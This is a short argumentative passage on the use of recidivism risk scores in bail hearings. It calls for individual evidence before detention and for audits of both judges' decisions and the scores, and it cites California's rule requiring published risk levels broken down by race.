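Bail calls for more caution. A court can reasonably use a low score as a reason to release someone, but a high score alone should never be enough to detain them. The prosecution should have to present evidence about the particular defendant and show that reminders, supervision or other measures short of jail would not work. Under this rule, some defendants will commit crimes that detention would have prevented. Judges, who have prejudices of their own, would still decide the hardest cases, so auditors need to compare the decisions as well as the scores. California already requires its courts' governing council to publish risk levels by race and by whether defendants were released or detained, under a statute quoted in *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (2025).
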